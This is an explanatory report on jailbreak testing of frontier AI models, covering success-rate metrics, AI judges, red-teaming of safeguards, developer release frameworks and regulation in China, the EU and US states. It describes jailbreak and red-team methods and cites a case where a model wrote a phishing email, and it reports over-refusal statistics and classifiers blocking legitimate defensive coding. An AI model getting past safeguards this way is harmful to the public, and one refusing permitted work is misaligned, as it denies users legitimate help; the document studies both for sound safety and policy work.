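# Jailbreak tests as a basis for governing frontier AI models

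## What a jailbreak test measures

In a jailbreak test, people or automated programs try to get an AI model to give harmful help that its developer meant it to withhold. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside researchers also run them. The tests matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models can write working software and answer expert questions in biology, and some of that ability would be as useful to a criminal as to a researcher.

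Developers add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers (smaller AI systems) to screen requests or answers and block those judged dangerous. They may also monitor accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets harmful help despite these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons, and is much more serious.

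Testing a model's safeguards differs from testing its capabilities. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* places capability evaluations before AI developers add safeguards, when the model is most capable and testers may use any available method, including further training. It places safeguard evaluations afterwards, and again whenever the developer changes the safeguards or gives the model a new tool. Judging the risk requires both results. A model that knows nothing useful about pathogens can fail every biology jailbreak test without endangering anyone, but the safety of a model with expert knowledge of them depends heavily on its safeguards.

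### One test item, from goal to score

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes records that show each step of a test. In one record, the model tested was Vicuna-13B, an older open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The harmful goal was a phishing email that tricks people into handing over their login details. An automated attacker turned this goal into an attack prompt, and the model answered with an email whose subject line urged the reader to update an account. A judge, the person or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help, then marked the item as a successful jailbreak. The record lists 30 queries in all, and five to reach the jailbreak.

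The tester repeats this for every goal in the set and works out the attack success rate:

attack success rate = goals with at least one answer judged harmful ÷ all goals tested

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is usually a share of goals, not of attacks. Some testers do count attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts with fixed attack templates against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a rate of 0.17%. But each of the 7,826 goals received six attempts. If the 80 successes fell on 80 different goals, the attacks achieved about 1% of the goals, six times the reported rate.

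The choice of prompts can distort a jailbreak test's results. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular early test set, ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model with that one weakness can fail nearly 5% of the test. Other sets contained questions that no model could answer, or that models answer without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts behind a published finding that jailbreaks succeed more than 80% of the time on forbidden political activities. They judged that answering one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would plainly be permitted.

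The strength of the attack matters as much, because a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. Testers who try several variants of an attack often report only the highest success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts that figure as a fair summary of the strongest variant, but objects that different variants may succeed on different goals. If one variant succeeds on ten goals out of a hundred and a second succeeds on ten others, the highest rate is 10%, but an attacker who uses both succeeds on 20%.

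A model may comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring method gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is. They also found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make the model worse at its task, an effect researchers now call the jailbreak tax.

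The jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, is not a reliable safeguard today. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on a range of Anthropic's models, using five science benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so jailbreaks may still reduce strong models' performance on longer tasks.

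### The judge

Jailbreak scores go most badly wrong when a judge decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used such a program to score attacks on three small open-weight models, and it gave one type of attack a success rate of 96.0%. An AI judge that required specific and convincing answers gave the same attack 2.7%. The researchers had no human labels to check each verdict against, but 31 of the 50 final answers they read from one model only restated the request, which makes the 96.0% hard to believe.

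Phrase-matching can undercount or overcount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it gave a refusal rate of 7.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 11.5% under a fuller judgement, because that model declines in conversational language. For GPT-5 mini, phrase-matching gave 32.8%, compared with 20.9% under the fuller judgement, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

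AI judges do better, though studies disagree on how much better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. On one set of answers, the best judge agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. On a second set, human labellers classed more than a third of the answers flagged by one widely used judge as failed attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges did little better than chance on average when compared with 6,642 human labels. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the latter's sample, which included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged and so left out the easy refusals. The sample can't explain the whole gap, because Mu's second set also left out refusals and the best judges still did well on it.

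Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what judge error does to a score. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then, for one attempt per goal,

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A jailbreak test can give two equally safe systems different scores, even when its judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, that system scores 0.60. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, that system scores 0.46. The scores differ only because the judge's errors vary with each system's style of answering.

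The formula bites hardest when the true rate is low, which is where the developers of the best-defended models would like to be. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the judge misses nothing but wrongly flags 5.8% of failures, like the best judge on Mu's first set. The expected score is about 7.7%, and roughly three in four of the reported jailbreaks are false. (A judge presumably errs less on flat refusals than on murky answers, so this is a rough figure.)

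One remedy for unreliable judges is to use a panel. Franco had five AI models from five companies re-examine every apparent success against Opus 4.8 and two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted only those that at least four of the five called harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes met this threshold, depending on the attack and the target. Individually, the five judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 answers harmful. A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* records cases in which AI judges agreed almost unanimously and the humans disagreed with them.

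### Who does the attacking

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, scored the same way for every model. It costs little to run, and anyone with the prompts can repeat it, so a developer can also train a model against it. In an adaptive test, the attacker, which can be another AI model, changes the attack based on the tested model's responses. In Franco's results for Opus 4.8, the most successful automated adaptive attack achieved 8.52% of its goals.

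Red-teaming is a structured effort, by people or automated attackers, to make a system fail. In expert red-teaming, skilled people do this work and often report their results as time spent. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, though they could still bypass every system in some way. The time needed also depends heavily on the type of harm. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same institute, put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

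Public competitions let outsiders attack models under common rules. An early example was the Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Some developers also run bug bounties, which are standing programs that reward people who report jailbreaks. Competitions and bounties find failures that a small team might miss, but a rate calculated from them means little on its own because the number of failures found depends on who took part and how long they tried.

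The public benchmarks that shaped the field are all static sets or began from one. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023. *HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models, JailbreakBench added a public store of attack records, and StrongREJECT added 313 new or better-chosen prompts and a scoring method. At least two of the four are now saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the top that the test hardly separates them. Stanford AIMS's entries in an online catalogue of benchmarks mark both *JailbreakBench* and *HarmBench* as saturated, the latter for the version in which testers make each request directly, with no attack around it. Scores still vary widely across models, however. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HarmBench scores from November 2025 that range from 0.98 for GPT-5 to 0.40 for Grok-4, out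 of a maximum of 1.

### Repeated attempts

Two models can get the same score on a jailbreak test and pose quite different risks. Suppose a test makes one attempt at each of 100 goals and reports a success rate of 2%. Every attempt may have an independent 2% chance of success, whatever the goal. Someone who tries 50 times then has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once, so a patient attacker will usually succeed and limits on retries would help a lot. Alternatively, attempts at two of the goals may always succeed and attempts at the other 98 always fail, so making 50 attempts at each goal would still give a success rate of 2%. In that case retrying doesn't help the attacker, and the developer has two vulnerabilities to fix, whose importance depends on what the two goals are.

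Real models fall somewhere between, and a single-attempt rate doesn't show where. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of two older Llama models' answers. Over most of the range, the average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20%, but the share of goals that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose because more goals went from no chance of success to a small one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, once each and with no jailbreak, and the stricter judge counted none of the answers as harmful. When they collected 100 answers to each request, half of the requests succeeded at least once.

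Some of that rise may come from errors by the judge, since each additional answer is another chance to flag a harmless one by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100.

The number of attempts can also determine which attack looks strongest. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method produced 392 answers per goal to choose from, while the second produced one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

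### False refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". A success rate therefore needs to be read alongside the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. JailbreakBench can measure both because it pairs each of its 100 harmful goals with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that misused donations.

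*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, graded from benign to dual-use, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A higher refusal rate did not mean that a model was better at telling riskier prompts from benign ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh by overall refusals, while Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions and refused no more of the dual-use prompts.

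The measured rate of false refusals also depends on the test. In the *Door-in-the-Face* experiments, models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. False refusals can also come from different safeguards. On another hard set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model declined a further 6.2%, so a developer who wanted fewer false refusals there would start with the classifier. A tester who switched that classifier off would be measuring a different product, both for false refusals and for jailbreaks.

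### The policy question

There are different views on how much weight jailbreak test results should carry when a developer or a government decides whether a frontier model may go on sale or stay online. One view is that regulators should adopt shared benchmark scores as the standard for every developer. Another is that they should require adaptive testing, because real attackers change their methods when the first attempt fails. A third is that robustness results, which measure how well safeguards withstand attack, are too weak to guide policy.

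## How developers use safeguard tests when they decide to release a model

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much a safeguard test should count. They set out their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are public documents that describe which severe risks a company looks for in a new model and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve commit to safeguards on the models they release, but only nine set conditions for halting a release.

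### From a dangerous ability to a decision

The process starts with a capability evaluation, in which testers check whether a new model has any of the abilities the company has named in advance as dangerous. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because an ability they miss triggers no safeguards. METR found a commitment to drawing out a model's full capabilities in seven of the twelve frameworks, but not in xAI's.

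If the model crosses a threshold, safeguards become a condition of release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. More capable models get stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than the company's Mythos 5.

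Testers then attack the safeguards, and what they look for depends on the attacker the company expects. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build one. One lucky answer would not be enough, so the company worried most about universal jailbreaks.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the people who do so work for the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At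 Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's framework, make the final decision.

### What result permits release

A framework could base the release decision on a numerical threshold, as xAI's once did. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The queries came from an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI (2025) kept the criterion in its December revision and repeated a plan to add more thresholds.

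xAI (2026) dropped the criterion from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, without giving a reason. The company still requires evaluations before public release and refers to risk tiers and safety margins, but its final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 was weaker than it looked. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. If it applied without them, a model could have passed even if known jailbreaks easily worked on it. Even with jailbreaks included, a model could have stayed just under 5% while reliably answering every question on one dangerous topic. The limit also didn't cover hacking. For that, xAI relied on training its models to refuse, on the grounds that outside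 testers had found them less capable than a human professional.

The other companies describe the standard in words. Anthropic recommends in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that any developer whose model could help people with basic technical training build a chemical or biological weapon present "a strong case" that its safeguards are difficult to jailbreak reliably and sustainably. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, the case should hold even for jailbreak attempts by a well-funded team. OpenAI's standard, "sufficiently minimized", is even less specific. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, approves of the general direction of the framework's safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which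 concerns compliance with Californian and EU law, does not replace that standard, and OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind and Meta also define their thresholds by the harm a model could do. In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind looks for the minimum abilities that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Meta asks how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic plan, and commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Neither definition includes a minimum score for safeguards. In December 2025, METR named only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

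There is a reasonable argument for relying on judgement. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question or which safeguards will be enough. A threshold set in 2025 would have been based on that year's attacks. But the company also concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. An outsider can check whether a model scored below 5%, at least if the test is public, but it is much harder to check whether a developer's case was strong.

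Anthropic's policy also contains a standard that falls between the two. The company promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This gives testers a definite baseline without setting an acceptable failure rate. But the comparison only works if someone runs the same attacks on the old and new systems, and attackers will have learned a good deal in the meantime.

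Competition can also change the standard for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It does promise to delay a highly capable model as long as necessary if Anthropic clearly leads the field. Whether a given red-teaming result blocks a release could therefore depend on what competitors have on the market.

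### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Fable 5.1

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

Anthropic tested the model's hacking ability with safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack. However, it decided that the results were strong enough to justify extra safeguards.

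Those safeguards work in two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a classifier examines whatever the check flags. If the system blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it on most of Anthropic's products. The classifiers caught every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests, so that test is saturated. The more informative results come from people and programs that were trying to get past the classifiers:

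| Tester | Effort | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model per session, eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | Roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
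| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No working attacks, and useful answers to two questions |

This is much more information than a single success rate, but the efforts are hard to compare because Anthropic gives hours only for Trajectory Labs. Readers cannot tell whether 10a Labs' prompts took a week of expert work or an afternoon of automated requests.

The Trajectory Labs result also depended on Anthropic's judgment. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that Fable 5.1 had stayed within its policy in all of them. In four cases the testers got a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. This may be right, but Anthropic does not present it as a test result. The testers beat the safeguards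 either four times or never, depending on what counts as a break, and Anthropic, which wrote the policy, decided what counted.

Overall, Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The term comes from a draft scale it published when it brought Fable 5 back after a suspension. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is severe on all four measures. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to discover might therefore get a lower rating, so Anthropic's finding doesn't rule out fairly serious failures.

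The card has a separate set of results for plainly harmful requests, with no attack around them, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Here Anthropic tested the model without its production classifiers:

| Model | Harmless answers, no system prompt | Harmless answers on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt, but better with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Anyone using these results to set a pass mark would first have to decide which product to test. Anthropic says most of the gap without a system prompt comes from questions about illegal drugs, where the model often discouraged use but gave procedural detail. It also describes its grading as deliberately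 conservative.

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card. The card's section on robustness testing covers cyber safeguards. For biology, the company states that Fable 5.1 has the same safeguards as Fable 5. This statement is weaker evidence than a new test, because a model that reasons or writes differently may respond differently to the same attack.

Published scores can also change after a release. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected results on four evaluations, including one on self-harm and one on honesty. The changelog lists the evaluations but not the size of the corrections. xAI deserves credit for recording the change, but anyone who relied on the first version was using wrong figures.

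### Results before and after safeguards

Outsiders can judge a model's risk only if the developer publishes test results from both before and after safeguards are added. If it publishes only the results after safeguards, outsiders can't tell how much damage a successful jailbreak would do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 review from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that a good result on a model with little knowledge doesn't show whether the same safeguards would protect a more capable successor.

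The review includes a small demonstration with four models from 2024. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored lower on the questions, at 55% and 45%. Both tests were needed to show that o1 had more dangerous knowledge to reveal than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro but complied less often than GPT-4o.

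At the time, few companies published both the capabilities of a model version that seldom refused and how well the finished model's safeguards held up. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic published only the first for its models, and Google published only the second for Gemini 1.5. Meta published one sentence on weapons risk for Llama 3.1, and the review found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

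Some risk ratings also mix the two. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, gives the lowest rating for weapons risk to a model that either does not respond to questions about such attacks or responds only with public information. An ignorant model and a knowledgeable one that refuses would both fit that description. (Microsoft does commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when it tests, which should separate them in practice.)

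Reporting has improved since then, at least at some companies. Anthropic now publishes cyber results with safeguards off and robustness results with them on in the same document, and OpenAI has added its safeguards reports to the release process. But the capability tests and red-teaming in the Fable 5.1 card used different tasks, so a reader cannot work out how much of the model's hacking ability a determined attacker could recover. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired throughout its capability tests and Opus 4.8 answered instead. That conclusion holds for someone who makes the request openly, but the relevant comparison for someone with a working jailbreak is Mythos 5.1.

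### When the results change a release

Safeguard tests can affect the form of a release as well as whether it goes ahead. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" by setting the cyber classifiers to block some harmless and borderline work while it tries to make them more robust and precise. Anthropic says it did this because the model is better at hacking, so the capability results prompted the change, and the classifiers' remaining weaknesses determined its form. The classifiers block more of legitimate users' defensive coding than those on Opus 5, but less than those on Fable 5 did at launch.

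In the same release, Anthropic loosened one restriction by letting any Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps people defend their own software. The model still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. xAI's 2026 framework includes similar options, such as limiting a model's full functions to trusted parties and giving consumers fewer features than businesses. A developer with a disappointing test result can therefore restrict the model's features, or who can use them, and still release it on schedule.

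## What laws and government bodies do with the results

A test result can have four kinds of legal effect. A law can set a pass mark that the product must reach. It can require developers to run and document tests without setting a pass mark. It can require developers to disclose what they found. Or a result can lead a government to intervene by restricting a model or asking for access to it. The US export-control order against Claude Fable 5 was one such intervention.

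Many regimes mix these effects, so the table goes by the main one:

| Regime | Main use of results | What it requires testers to do |
|---|---|---|
| China's standard for generative AI services | Pass mark | Put set questions to the model and count acceptable answers and refusals |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required evidence | "Adversarial testing", by a method the provider chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Follow the developer's own framework |
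| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Follow the developer's own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Follow the developer's own framework |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Trigger for intervention | Measure hacking ability on a classified benchmark |

China requires a minimum score and the EU requires an attack on the safeguards, but none of these regimes requires both.

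### China's pass mark

China's rules are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative AI services offered to the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" means the standard is recommended and not binding in itself. Its force comes from China's filing system, which requires companies to register such services with the authorities. The introduction lists filing and registration among the work the standard supports.

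A tester first builds three banks of questions and then draws a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed content risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

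The main text sets the 90% figure as a requirement. The two refusal figures appear only in an appendix marked "for reference", while the main text requires only that the model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Under the appendix's method, however, a model is non-compliant if its output misses even one of the expected results.

The limit on false refusals is a strength. A provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject, because the model must answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Few developers elsewhere have committed to a numerical limit on false refusals.

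Like xAI's old limit, which was also 5%, the mark for harmful questions can let a model pass even if it fails completely on one type of risk. The bank of questions to refuse must cover 17 types of risk, with at least 20 questions on each. Suppose a bank of 500 has exactly 20 questions on promoting terrorism, and a model answers all 20 but refuses the other 480. It would normally pass with a refusal rate of 96%, despite having no safeguard on that subject. A separate minimum for each type of risk would fix this, but would need more questions per type to give consistent results.

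A sample of 300 questions is big enough to measure an overall refusal rate. A model passes if it answers no more than 15 of the questions it should refuse. If the questions are independent draws, a model that would refuse 97% of such questions in the long run passes about 98% of the time, and one that would refuse 93% passes about 10% of the time. Chance is therefore a small problem compared with the choice of questions.

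The standard sets the size and coverage of the question banks, but assessors must write or collect the questions themselves, so two services that both score 96% may have faced tests of very different difficulty. One way to make a model safer, according to the Standardization Administration of China, is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then retest. The assessment method doesn't require the final test questions to be new to the model. Testers must update the banks at least once a month, which helps, but a provider could still train on that month's questions before the test.

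More importantly for jailbreaks, the scored tests don't require anyone to attack the model. A tester asks the questions and counts the answers. The standard also requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and other adversarial attacks, but the assessor checks this by reviewing documents and logs. A service could have excellent paperwork and a 99% refusal rate and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that anyone can find online.

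The risks the standard covers also differ from those in Western frontier frameworks. Its 31 types include inciting subversion, discrimination, infringing intellectual property and defaming someone. Biological weapons and hacking are not listed by name, although the catch-all for content prohibited by law could cover instructions for either. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the dangers that most concern frontier developers. The standard was written mainly to control public content, so it would be unfair to fault it for this.

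It is also hard to know how strictly the authorities apply the rules. The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek, which also have to meet it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard in May 2026, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

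### The EU's duty to test

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making jailbreak tests a legal duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

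The article doesn't specify a method for adversarial testing. Several weeks of expert red-teaming would clearly count, but a provider might argue that a few hundred fixed attack prompts are enough. The reference to the state of the art makes that argument harder as attacks improve. It also saves legislators from naming a benchmark that models could soon saturate.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. They also promise to test how well the safeguards work under attack. The breadth and depth of this testing should depend on how heavily the developer relies on those safeguards when judging the risk acceptable.

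This rule is sensible because safeguards matter more when a model has more dangerous knowledge. But "sufficiently robust" is no easier to check than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". The code also binds only those who sign it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

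Article 55 of the Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A bad jailbreak result could therefore lead to an intervention in the EU too, though no score automatically causes one.

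In December 2026 these powers were four months old, and much still depends on what the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, will accept as adequate testing. The Act allows providers to show compliance through harmonised European standards once these exist. A shared jailbreak benchmark could become part of EU practice through such a standard, without a change to Article 55.

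### Disclosure in three US states

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to explain their own approach to safety and publish what they find. None prescribes a jailbreak test or a minimum score.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks. They must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it is deployed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in that report, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

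SB 53 turns some of a developer's own promises into legal duties. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general could enforce a numerical promise, like xAI's old limit, far more easily than one without numbers. The law therefore gives developers a reason to leave numbers out, though there is no evidence that this was why xAI dropped its limit.

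New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, lists much the same duties as California's law. Developers must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. A developer can include these summaries in a system card. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety if it justifies the redactions and keeps records.

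The earlier 2025 text was stricter about testing. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have made developers record specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that text and replaces it with a new article. Such records would be particularly useful for jailbreak tests, because the choice of judge or the number of attempts can change a result completely, and a published summary can omit both.

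Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the other two. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

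The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, so a biology jailbreak fits the definition well. For cyberattacks, however, the definition covers only conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight", so it may not cover an attack in which someone jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step. A developer could then have no duty under the bill to report its tests against such misuse, although many would do so anyway.

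Discovering a jailbreak wouldn't by itself trigger the bill's duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents are harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of theft, loss of control and deception by the model. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that nobody has yet used fits none of these categories. The developer might have to mention it in its next transparency report, but the model could have been on sale for months by then.

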